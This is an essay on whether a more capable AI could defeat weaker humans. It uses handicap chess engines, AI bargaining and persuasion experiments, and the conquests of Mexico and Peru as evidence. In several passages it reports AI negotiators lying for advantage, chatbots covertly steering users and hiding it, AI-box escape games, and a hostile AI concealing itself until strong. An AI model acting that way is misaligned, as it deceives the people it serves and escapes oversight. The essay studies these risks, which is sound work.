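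The next step was to train networks on handicap games. Kolby Mcgowan, who generates training games for the project, describes the method in Kaufman's thread *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*. A Leela network plays a piece down against a second network that imitates human play, and the two never switch colours. A network trained on these games therefore learns good handicap play for one colour and typical human play for the other, which lets the program look for moves that people are likely to miss. Training takes only 100,000 to 500,000 games because it starts from an already strong network.

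A further problem lay in how the program thinks ahead. It examines a tree of possible moves and replies, and the longer it searches, the more attention it gives to the replies that turn out best. After enough searching, its imagined opponent plays like a champion and refutes every trap. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, describes a remedy. For the opponent's moves, the program searches normally up to a set limit and then freezes the proportions in which it has tried each reply. From then on it samples replies in those proportions, including the bad ones, while it goes on improving its own moves. Joshi compared the two methods at queen odds against a fixed opponent:

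| Positions examined per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search, more computation eventually made the program worse at beating a weaker player, but it kept improving when its search kept assuming the opponent could make mistakes. This change added about 150 Elo points to the programs' results against people online.

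So to be good at beating people from a bad position, an engine needed a model of the mistakes they make as well as far greater skill at chess. titotal's games tested Stockfish at a task nobody had designed it for, and some readers of the original post predicted that an engine trained for handicap games would do far better.

*The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* puts Leela's strength without a queen at 2000 to 2700, depending on how much time the players have. These figures predate the specialised networks. titotal had a Lichess rating of 1600 in games of moderate speed. If the ratings are on the same scale, a rough estimate of titotal's expected score is about 9% even at Leela's lowest rating, compared with the roughly 90% titotal scored against Stockfish.

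### Grandmasters who start a knight ahead

Before the engine Leela, grandmasters could expect to beat an engine that started without a knight. In 2020 David Smerdon lost the first game of such a match to the engine Komodo and won the other five, according to *Ways to improve winning chances against a stronger player*. A later version, Komodo Dragon, won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10 in three matches against grandmasters. That was the best result an engine had achieved at a moderate speed when Marcogio9 (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*, announced Leela's specialised network. The new network won 14 of 18 games in an unofficial match against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman.

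Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) offers a cleaner comparison because the two opponents, David Navara and Awonder Liang, are elite grandmasters with almost identical ratings. In March 2024, Navara easily beat the version that relied on contempt. In December, Liang lost to the version with the specialised network.

Results against the best players followed in 2025. In the table, "3+2" means the human has three minutes for the game plus two seconds for each move.

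| Date | Human player | Missing piece | Time | Leela's wins, draws, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Navara | knight | mostly 3+2 | 2, 2, 6 |
| December 2024 | Liang | knight | mostly 3+2 | 6, 7, 1 |
| January 2025 | Benjamin | knight | 60+30 | 1, 5, 2 |
| January 2025 | Caruana | knight | 3+2 | 8, 1, 0 |
| May 2025 | Nakamura | knight | 3+2 | 13, 2, 1 |
| mid-2025 | Nakamura | rook | 3+2 | 7, 5, 2 |

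Fabiano Caruana was second in the world rankings at the time. Hikaru Nakamura is one of the strongest players of blitz, in which games last a few minutes. Kaufman (2025), in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, reports that Nakamura had planned only three games but, after losing two of them, kept playing in the hope of a second win, which he never got. His score was still better than those of other leading players. Members of the world's top 50 had taken only 4% of the points in 80 earlier games against the same version and had won none of them.

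Kaufman thought a fast match between Nakamura and the chess engine Leela would be "pretty competitive" if Leela started without a rook instead of without a knight. Leela won 9½ to 4½. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) that the result surprised Nakamura, who had thought the missing rook would help him more.

Nakamura's surprise is better evidence for the argument from intelligence gaps than Lee Sedol's in 2016. Lee judged AlphaGo by old games, and it had improved since then. Nakamura had just lost 14–2 to nearly the same program and still overestimated how much two more points of material would help him. The evidence is thin, though, because even if he and Leela had been evenly matched at rook odds, Leela would still have had about a 9% chance of winning at least seven of the nine decisive games. Kaufman had also moved the program to a somewhat faster computer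 between the matches.

Nakamura complained during the match that the program avoided trading pieces, even when trading was objectively the strongest move. titotal's method was to seek such trades when ahead in material. Kaufman explains that it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4, whoever the opponent is. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler noticed in 2024 that finding the best moves matters much less in handicap games than keeping up the tension, and that Leela often has to give up even more material to create winning chances.

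### The estimates of March 2025

In March 2025, after the search-contempt upgrade, Kaufman estimated the Lichess blitz rating a person would need to break even with each program in games of five minutes plus three seconds a move. It was about 2550 at queen odds, 3050 at rook odds and 3200 at knight odds. Only a few people were rated above 3000, and Magnus Carlsen, at 3131, would have been the underdog even with an extra knight. At queen odds, by his estimate, a typical International Master should win, but a typical FIDE Master, a strong tournament player rated about 2300, should lose.

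Kaufman recalled that ten years earlier, the best engine and ordinary grandmasters were about equal in blitz at knight odds. Some people might have imagined the same result at rook odds one day, but suggesting queen odds would have seemed like a joke. In long games, engines of that period could barely hold their own at knight odds against a player rated 2100. Kaufman concluded that chess is more complicated than people had thought.

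That is an unusually direct admission of error from someone who had worked on handicap games for years and knew how strong the engines were. The people who knew most about the subject had underestimated how far skill could make up for missing pieces. But they had also been forecasting ten years of engineering, so part of their error, like part of Lee Sedol's, was in judging how fast the programs would improve.

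### Rook odds in Jerusalem

Online blitz results don't show whether people lose because of the machine's skill or because they are in a hurry. An event in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025 tested this by giving each player 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move. According to the Leela Chess Zero project, 19 strong players competed in one room, where they could not secretly consult an engine, and were offered prize money for wins and draws. In 31 games at rook odds, Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, although it moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on a home computer.

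The organisers gave Leela a performance rating of 2321, meaning the rating at which those results would be the expected ones. Anyone can check this with the Elo formula:

1. Leela's score is 18 + 8 × ½ = 22 points out of 31, and the humans' score is 9.
2. The ratio of the two scores is 22/9, or 2.44.
3. Every 400 rating points multiply the ratio by ten, so the gap is 400 × log₁₀(2.44), or about 155 points.
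4. The humans' average rating was 2166, and 2166 + 155 = 2321.

With 31 games, the margin of error runs from about 2220 to 2460. The true figure may be towards the top of this range, because 12 of the 17 people who played at rook odds were aged 12 to 23 and were probably better than their official ratings. Leela's performance rating was also higher against stronger opponents, reaching 2417 against players with master titles. The program plays as if its opponent were good enough to score 50%, so it often allows an early draw by repetition when the opening goes badly. Weaker players took these draws, while stronger ones played on and often lost.

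Lichess gives each player an accuracy score for a game by comparing their moves with Stockfish's. Nobody won at rook odds with an accuracy below 97%, and some people lost with 90% to 92%. They seldom lost through an obvious blunder. Leela kept the position complicated until they overlooked something, and one serious error was usually enough to make the game close. The five human winners simplified into winning endings, as titotal had done against Stockfish.

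Leela's results in smaller samples from the same event were mixed. It won both its games at knight odds, one against the highest-rated player. In five games after giving up both knights, it won one, drew three and lost one, for a performance rating of only 1743. Kaufman had expected it to do better, based on its results in faster games, and suspected that three underrated players aged 12 or 13 were partly responsible for the low rating.

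### A queen for a knight

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a contest in March 2026 in which Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to finish ahead of Leela over 30 consecutive blitz games. Leela played without its queen, and the human played without the queenside knight. The first few hundred games, at three minutes each, were so one-sided that Kaufman added a second per move. It still took several days for anyone to succeed. Jeffery Xiong, an American grandmaster rated above 2700 in blitz, won 20 to 14 after a losing first day. Nobody else reached an even score, and the next best, International Master Felix Xie, scored 25 to 32.

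Xiong's margin was not large, since a player exactly as good as the program would score 20 or more out of 34 up to one time in five. Xiong found that earlier practice in very fast games at full queen odds had helped. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, and people often failed to win endings in which they were still a piece ahead.

The programmer Christopher Whittington argued in *Queen for Knight challenge* (2026) that blitz proves nothing because players make blind errors too easily at that speed, and he asked for games of 30 minutes or an hour. Kaufman accepted that the program's rating would be several hundred points lower in long games. But few titled players will play those for a small prize, and cheating is harder to detect in them. Another forum member pointed out that an engine starting so far behind cannot win, or even draw, unless the human makes a mistake. That is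 true, but the wins aren't accidental, because the program chooses positions in which people tend to make mistakes.

### How much time is worth

The organisers of the Jerusalem event compared its long games with 59 blitz games that Leela played at rook odds against grandmasters in the world's top 50. Leela's performance rating was 2909 in the blitz games and 2321 in the long ones, a difference of almost 600 points. Most of this difference comes from the extra time rather than the handicap, since people are usually estimated to play about 500 points better in long games than in blitz. Leela moved quickly in both, so nearly all the benefit of the extra time went to the people.

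*The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* estimates that each point of material changes Leela's results by about 70 Elo points, though this is only a rough average. At that rate, the extra time was worth about eight points of material to the human players, or nearly a queen.

Individual matches show the same pattern. Liang won none of ten games at 3+2 but won one and drew three of the four slower games. Grandmaster Joel Benjamin, rated 2473, far below Caruana, beat Leela 4½ to 3½ at knight odds in January 2025, in games of an hour a side. Days later, Caruana took half a point from nine blitz games. Blass (2025), in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, quotes Kaufman's report that Benjamin's final game was "a miracle draw" for Leela from a losing position. *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* reports that an early version of the program won 178 games, drew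 two and lost none against strong opponents when each side had a minute plus a second a move.

Having slightly less time also raises the rating a player needs to break even at queen odds. Kaufman (2025), in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, cites a survey of games played at three minutes plus two seconds a move that put this rating at 2767, about 200 points above the estimate for five minutes plus three seconds.

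People would gain less from extra time if the machine used it too. After the first day of the Benjamin match, Leela's operators raised the number of positions it examined per move from 20,000 to 30,000, and it outscored Benjamin in the remaining games. It then played about 500 online games without a real loss. Kaufman acknowledged that this could be a coincidence, but Joshi's results also suggest that deeper search now helps.

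### Biases in the online games

By December 2025, Leela's handicap programs had played more than a million games on Lichess. The blogger behind *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* sorted a large number of them by handicap, speed and human rating, and suspects that they flatter the machine:

- People who start winning tend to stop or choose a smaller handicap, while people who keep losing are curious enough to continue.
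- Leela moves fast, and many people copy its pace and play worse than usual.

The blogger thought these two effects inflated Leela's estimated ratings by perhaps a couple of hundred points. A commenter suggested a third, that people may resign more readily than usual because the games are unrated. A single enthusiast can also distort the figures, and one person supplied more than a thousand games to one group. Other accounts overstate how well people do. One player with a blitz rating of about 2470 reported playing some 70 games at queen odds, until the total score passed 50%. Stopping at that point makes the player look better than a fixed number of games would.

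Most of these problems didn't arise in Jerusalem, because each person played two games, with money at stake and plenty of time. The conclusion that a strong program can overcome a rook handicap against many masters therefore doesn't depend on the online data, though the estimates for other handicaps mostly do.

The blogger also writes that playing Leela "feels like playing chess while tired", because the human keeps blundering and the occasional win doesn't seem hard. Someone who loses this way may well blame each defeat on a separate slip, without seeing that the opponent keeps creating the chances to slip. Mr. Humman, the small-town player in Yudkowsky's story, explains his defeat in much the same way.

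### What the results say about resources and skill

titotal's general claim has survived, because a large enough handicap still wins. A reader of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* who had played about 15 ordinary games of chess in a lifetime took on Leela without its bishops and knights, a handicap of 12 points. After nine games, one of them a stalemate, the reader won by trading pieces until Leela had too few moves left to cause trouble. Nobody has built an engine that beats competent players with only a king.

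People misjudged how large a handicap an engine could overcome. In 2023 an extra queen seemed like enough for a casual player, but two years later it wasn't enough for many masters in fast games. Programmers had found a better way to use the skill that engines already had, so tests against Stockfish had given people false confidence. No one knows how much further this can go. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that a program could study a particular person's past games and exploit that person's habits, which current programs don't do.

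This supports the premise that people overlook more of a strong opponent's real options than they imagine false ones, but only for one game and one kind of forecast. It also means that a test of whether people can contain an AI is informative about safety margins only if the AI is trying to beat those people and has practised doing so. A strong system with a different goal may look far easier to contain.

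Leela's practice would be hard to copy outside chess. Leela played hundreds of thousands of complete games against imitation humans, each with a clear result. Real wars can't be repeated 400,000 times for practice, and the usefulness of a simulated war depends on how accurately it models the world. Some smaller contests, such as conversations, are much easier to repeat.

Chess also protects the weaker side unusually well. The game has no secrets, inventions or betrayals, which titotal expects to help the more intelligent side in a real conflict. The human player knows from the first move that there is an opponent and how much material each side has. A commenter on titotal's post argued that a hostile AI would stay hidden while it was weak, so people would not know a contest had begun until they had lost their advantage.

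Other differences favour people. The AI's handicap could be far larger than a queen if it faced the world's armies while still depending on humans for electricity, as titotal imagines. People could also get help from a second AI if they had one they could trust, whereas under Kaufman's rules, anyone suspected of consulting an engine could not receive the prize.

The human players in these matches also learned from losses that did them no harm. titotal needed about 50 games to beat Stockfish at rook odds, and Xiong lost the first day's play before winning the prize. A handicap that people can exploit only after a long run of losses would not protect them in a conflict that happens once.

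## Losing without noticing: bargaining and persuasion by stronger AI

A chess player who loses to the chess engine Leela knows it, but outside games people often aren't told how well they did. A person who sells a house learns the price but not how much more the buyer would have paid. Someone who changes their mind during a conversation may feel that they have learned something, whether or not they have.

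A stronger opponent could therefore beat the same people repeatedly without their noticing. If people judge opponents partly by past results, as premise 3 suggests, losses they don't notice would not lower their confidence.

### Why bargainers can't see the score

Suppose a homeowner would accept anything above $400,000 and a buyer would pay up to $500,000. Any price in between leaves both of them better off than no deal, so they are dividing the $100,000 difference, which negotiation researchers call the surplus. At $440,000, the seller gets 40% of the surplus and the buyer gets 60%. The seller can't work out these shares because the buyer keeps the $500,000 limit private.

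Experience corrects some wrong guesses about the other side's limit but not others. A seller who guesses $550,000 will ask for too much, be refused and revise the guess. A seller who guesses $450,000 will ask for about that much and get it, so the guess will seem right. *Claiming a large slice of a small pie* uses this asymmetry to explain why bargainers in three studies underestimated the surplus and so overestimated their share of it. The bias can arise even if people's first guesses are right on average.

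The seller who settles for $450,000 cannot detect the loss, because nothing that happens afterwards reveals that a better outcome was available.

People can also miss a loss that is on record. Glaser and Weber (2007), in *Why inexperienced investors do not learn*, asked 215 customers of an online broker to estimate the past returns on their own shares, and the customers could hardly do so correctly. *Disposed to be Overconfident* (2025) offers a partial explanation. Investors are quicker to sell shares that have risen than shares that have fallen, and they remember gains better than losses. Anyone who judges their performance by the profits they have cashed in will therefore overrate it.

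### An office market run by AI agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested whether people represented by a weaker AI would get worse deals, and whether they would notice. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees, each with $100 to spend, let the company's AI, Claude, buy and sell belongings for them. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade and at what prices. Their AI agents then advertised the goods, haggled and closed deals on the office chat system without consulting anyone.

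The company ran four copies of the market in parallel, with the same people and goods. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later met to hand over the goods.

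For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, or about 13% and 12% of the mean price of $20.05. Opus also completed about two more deals per person. In one case it sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

In the real market, the average person made 2.7 sales and 2.7 purchases. At that rate, having the weaker agent would cost someone roughly $14. This may overstate the difference in bargaining skill, because the estimates come only from completed deals, and Opus may also have been better at finding good opportunities.

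The employees' instructions made less difference than the model did. Some asked for a tough negotiator, but their agents were no more likely to sell an item and did not pay less for what they bought. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from their higher asking prices.

Afterwards, Anthropic showed participants the results of all four markets and asked them to rate the deals, without saying which model had acted for them. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, Haiku's deals averaged 4.06 and Opus's averaged 4.05. People were slightly more satisfied with Opus's deals, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

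### What a split of 17 to 11 can show

Twenty-eight people had Opus in one of the mixed markets and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the two sets of purchases and sales, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results.

If people had no idea which results were better, each ranking would be like a coin toss. The chance of 17 or more heads in 28 tosses is about 17%, and an equally lopsided result in Haiku's favour would be just as likely. A split at least this uneven would therefore occur about 34% of the time, so the result is compatible with pure guessing.

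The result is also compatible with many people noticing. The true share who would prefer their Opus results could be anywhere from about 40% to 78%. If it were two thirds, a sample of 28 would have only a 38% chance of reaching the usual threshold for statistical significance, which requires at least 20 people to choose Opus. Detecting a preference of the observed 61% with reasonable reliability would take about 170 people.

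The Decoder's headline, *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, adds that the losers don't notice, but the sample is too small to establish that. Anthropic also calls the inequality imperceptible to participants, although it says more research is needed.

The survey questions measured noticing only indirectly. People ranked whole bundles of goods, and someone who got a snowboard they wanted might not care about a few dollars. A price of $23 for a $20 item may seem fair to most people, so the fairness ratings don't show that anyone would have overlooked a larger loss. Nobody actually lost money by having Haiku bargain for them, because the real market used only Opus.

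However, participants in the survey could compare four outcomes for the same belongings, which made the loss easier to see than it would be in real life. An ordinary customer with a weak agent sees only one outcome. This is a better reason than the 17–11 split to expect such losses to go unnoticed.

### When people do the haggling

In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), business students at the end of a negotiation course also bargained directly with GPT-5, a 2025 model, over the price of a property. In 68 negotiations, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus on average and the students took 39.7%, close to the split in the example of the house. GPT-5 was always the buyer, which may account for some of the difference.

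GPT-5 had no clear advantage in a second exercise, a job negotiation covering several terms. The students took 53.8% of the surplus, a difference from an even split small enough to be chance. They had just received extra coaching for this kind of negotiation, in which both sides can gain by trading concessions, such as a lower salary for a better location.

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) describes a weakness that may have limited GPT-5 here. In its experiments, AI negotiators often worked out early and accurately what the other side wanted, but failed to use this knowledge to trade one concession for another. Requiring them to phrase each offer as an explicit exchange didn't help.

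A stronger model still tends to beat a weaker one when they bargain. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) simulated haggling over cars, electronics and houses with an older generation of models, and found that larger models got better prices both as buyers and as sellers. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) likewise concludes that a model's capability determines how much of the possible gain from a deal it realises.

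Deception may be part of the advantage. When AIs negotiated with each other in *PieArena*, those that lied more than their opponents tended to take a slightly larger share. Several models lied more when price was the only issue, probably because the other side can't easily check claims about costs or rival offers. The other side may therefore never learn that the claims were false.

### Steering a shopper's choice

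*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports a much larger test of whether people notice an AI working towards its own goal. The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. They secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some readers used an ordinary search engine, and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models.

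The last column of the table shows how accurately readers could name the promoted books afterwards. Readers who had noticed no bias scored zero.

| How the system promoted the sponsored books | Readers who chose one | Accuracy in naming promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
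| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

About 20% of readers would have picked a sponsored book by chance, but about 60% did with the persuasive chatbot. Fewer than a quarter of the readers it worked on reported any bias. The tactics most closely linked to success were raising doubts about the other books and giving them flat, perfunctory descriptions. A reader is unlikely to spot these tactics without knowing how the chatbot would have described the same books to someone else.

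Hiding the attempt cut the chatbot's lead over chance by about half, from 41 percentage points to 21.

It is less clear that the readers lost anything. Salvi and colleagues offered each of them a dollar in place of the book. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, and the groups did not differ significantly. After learning about the sponsorship, about 5% of readers in the persuasion groups changed their minds and took the money. The chatbot usually got the outcome it was aiming for, but readers in the persuasion groups seemed to value their books about as much as the other readers did, so an AI may be able to outmanoeuvre people without leaving them worse off.

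People can also fail to notice when something influences their opinions. In *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2025), 2,582 people wrote about public issues with an autocomplete tool that favoured one side. In a later survey, their opinions had moved towards the tool's position, and most were unaware of its bias. The topics included the death penalty and whether felons should vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

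### AI against champion debaters

The strongest evidence that AI can out-persuade skilled people comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. In the first three, listeners rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged written messages for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. As a baseline, other listeners chatted with an AI about something non-political.

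The AI beat every group of human persuaders:

| Human persuaders | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 4.1 |

The debaters, four of them world champions, chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Before the second round, they spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They then wrote longer messages containing more facts, but their results improved by only one point, which could be chance. No individual persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

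The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. Without those limits, it wrote about 294 words per message in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers cut its messages to about 55 words and delayed its replies to match the debaters' pace, the measured difference between the two was zero, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

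In the fourth experiment, the AI competed with canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. Each listener had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity. Compared with the baseline, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted listeners again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither side had a detectable effect on a new decision about four and a half months later.

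### Whether the listeners lost anything

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. By this standard, someone who changes their mind because of true and relevant facts has lost nothing.

Listeners could barely tell true claims from false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people felt they had learned as much from them. Even someone confident that they can resist manipulation would have to check the claims to know whether they had been informed or misled, and an unaided listener can't check dozens of claims in a quarter of an hour.

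### Does an advantage of volume count as intelligence?

The AI was the more capable persuader, whether it succeeded through better arguments or more of them, because a capability gap is a difference in results.

However, the AI's advantage appears to come from writing faster, which matters a great deal for the argument from intelligence gaps. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down, and the number of claims predicted the size of the effect very well across the different groups of people and AIs. Writing faster is a resource advantage, like having extra time on a chess clock. At an equal pace, the AI did not outperform the best human persuaders. In Vernor Vinge's terms, this is evidence of a faster mind rather than a qualitatively better one.

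Speed and skill are hard to separate completely. A fast typist who knew nothing about the topic could not produce 37 relevant claims in 14 minutes, because that takes wide knowledge and the ability to fit it to what the listener has just said. And in a real contest, nobody can make the AI slow down.

But the claims didn't have to be true to persuade, so some of the advantage may come from fluency rather than knowledge. The number of claims can't be the whole explanation either. The coached debaters made 1.6 more claims per conversation, a rise of 54%, so they must have made between four and five in total. The slowed-down AI made more than twice as many and did no better, so something else in the debaters' messages must have made up the difference.

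The experiment's rules may also have increased the AI's speed advantage. Human persuaders could not paste in prepared text, or even start typing while they waited for a reply. A fairer test of intelligence would give each debater a library of checked facts and several assistants to help draft replies. If the gap closed, the AI's lead would be mostly a resource advantage that people could match with enough staff. Any remaining gap would probably mean that the AI was choosing better arguments.

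If volume is the whole explanation, the results still support premise 1, that a more capable agent can get its way against opposition. But they give little support to premise 2, that weaker agents can't list the stronger one's options, because people can easily predict that a machine will write faster than a person and overwhelm its listener with facts. Rules could also limit how much the machine writes. People would have no such obvious remedy against an AI that won with short messages at human speed.

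### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

The listeners in these experiments were paid to discuss a topic someone else had chosen. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a general-purpose assistant and recruited 3,160 American voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began.

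For the next eight weeks, some of the voters used a version of the chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. It was to raise the subject only when it fitted naturally, at most once per conversation and in a sentence or two. The other voters used an ordinary version, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view.

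The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, which is within the margin of error, while the one open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the hidden persuasion had a small but detectable effect, about a tenth as large as the open conversation's.

One reason was that the chatbot had few opportunities to persuade. It mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and after five weeks only a third of the voters it was meant to persuade had seen it mention the subject. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings, but 40% still never encountered the subject.

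But scarcity is only part of the explanation, because even among people who did hear the chatbot's side, the estimated effect was only about a fifth of the open conversation's. Its remarks about basic income totalled about 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. This fits the finding that AI persuades mainly through volume, since an argument short enough to escape notice can include few facts.

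Voters in the hidden-instruction group still rated the assistant as slightly more biased, and were a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it. People who had the open conversation were far more likely to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, yet they changed their views much more. Noticing the attempt did not protect them, just as the warning and labels did little to protect Salvi's readers.

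The comparison between 1 point and 21 probably exaggerates the lasting difference. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards and cancelled a planned follow-up survey. If that effect faded as much as the AI's effect did in Hackenburg's experiments, 21 points would shrink to about 3 within several months.

### From experiments to real influence

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that AIs' success in experiments has not given them influence in the world, because they "can't make you listen". Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also doubts that the advantage carries over to the world outside the lab, but adds that researchers understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity. Linch also counts building relationships and changing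 what a group takes to be common knowledge as persuasion, and a 15-minute conversation with a stranger tests neither of these.

Velez's experiment tested one secret change to a chatbot's instructions, of the kind a company might make. The chatbot had no plan from week to week and could not decide whom to approach or when to wait. An AI with its own goal might use its opportunities better, though it would still need people to talk to it.

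A stronger AI might also need to persuade far fewer people. Voters who rarely discuss politics with a chatbot are protected because it has few chances to persuade them, but an engineer whose job is to read an AI's output all day and decide what it may do would not have that protection. In Yudkowsky's "AI box" games, one person plays an AI and tries to talk another, the gatekeeper, into releasing it. These games are closer to the engineer's situation, but their transcripts are secret, so outsiders can't study how any gatekeeper was persuaded.

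## The European conquests as evidence

Some writers on AI treat the European conquests of the sixteenth century as the nearest thing in history to a conflict with a much more capable opponent, because small groups of Spaniards overthrew states in Mexico and Peru that had thousands of times as many people. The conquests also had no outside party to enforce rules, and the losers lost control of their societies, whereas persuasion and bargaining experiments last minutes or weeks and follow rules that a researcher sets.

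### Three small forces

The best-known version of the comparison is by Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts. Kokotajlo was answering people who thought an AI could take over the world only if it were stronger than everyone else combined. The essay describes three campaigns:

- Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men and 13 horses. In August 1521 he and his allies took the capital of the Aztec empire, which had several million people.
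- Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured its ruler.
- Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, took key ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal within a few years of helping to plan the campaign in 1506.

Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally take over a large region even if it has a tiny share of the resources, knows little about the place at first and quarrels internally. Its technology and cunning need to be only slightly better than its opponents'.

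A thought experiment supports the claim about cunning. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them to use it and left, even though they would have known the country far better than he did. In this account, the Spaniards also had the advantage of experience. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, and the Portuguese had spent decades seizing ports and building forts along the African coast.

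Kokotajlo, who is not a historian, wrote the essay after reading Wikipedia articles. To guard against hindsight, he then wrote down predictions before reading William Prescott's histories of the two conquests, and scored them in *predictions questions about conquistadors*. The precaution was sensible, but Prescott wrote in the 1840s. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck, 2024) reviews eight recent books whose approach differs sharply from Prescott's. The books drop the question of how a few Spaniards defeated huge empires as misleading.

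### Mexico, from the first ships to the siege

The Mexica, who ruled the Aztec empire from the island city of Tenochtitlan, had good information about what they could see. Camilla Townsend reports in *Burying the White Gods* (2003) that their ruler Moctezuma had people watch the sea after a Spanish ship appeared in 1517. When Cortés landed two years later, court painters recorded the numbers of men, boats and horses (which they called deer). Messengers then reported on every stage of the Spaniards' march.

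But Moctezuma did not know where the strangers came from or how many more there were. A later chronicle describes him asking priests and sages to search their records. They found nothing, although one man said that the first visitors were only scouting a route for others. The Spaniards could draw on printed reports of earlier voyages. In July 1520, over a year before the conquest ended, the artist Albrecht Dürer admired Aztec treasures in Brussels. The Mexica still had no settled name for the people who had sent the treasures there.

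On the way inland, Cortés fought the Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Mexica, and wrote that he had burnt more than ten of their villages. The Tlaxcalans soon changed sides and became his most important allies. Moctezuma offered the Spaniards yearly tribute if they turned back, and apparently tried at least twice to have them killed.

Townsend argues that Moctezuma's decision to let the Spaniards into his capital in November 1519 was calculated, not naive. He knew that they won battles on open ground. If his army failed to win quickly just outside the capital, subject peoples who obeyed the Mexica because of their strength would rebel. Inside the city, his people could watch the Spaniards, who depended on their hosts for food. He may have hoped that they would eventually leave.

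Cortés claimed to have arrested Moctezuma a week later and ruled through him for months. Townsend, following the historian Francis Brooks, thinks the arrest probably came only in April 1520. Cortés sent nobody news that winter of the arrest he claimed, and his account describes Moctezuma sometimes as a prisoner and sometimes as in control. Cortés also had a legal reason to claim an earlier date. The Spanish king could annex only lands that submitted voluntarily or that he won in a just war, and an early submission would turn later resistance into rebellion.

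The date affects Kokotajlo's argument too. He gave Cortés more than a 10% chance of winning without the help of disease, mainly because Cortés had supposedly ruled Mexico for months before smallpox arrived. If Townsend is right, Cortés was a guest for most of that time.

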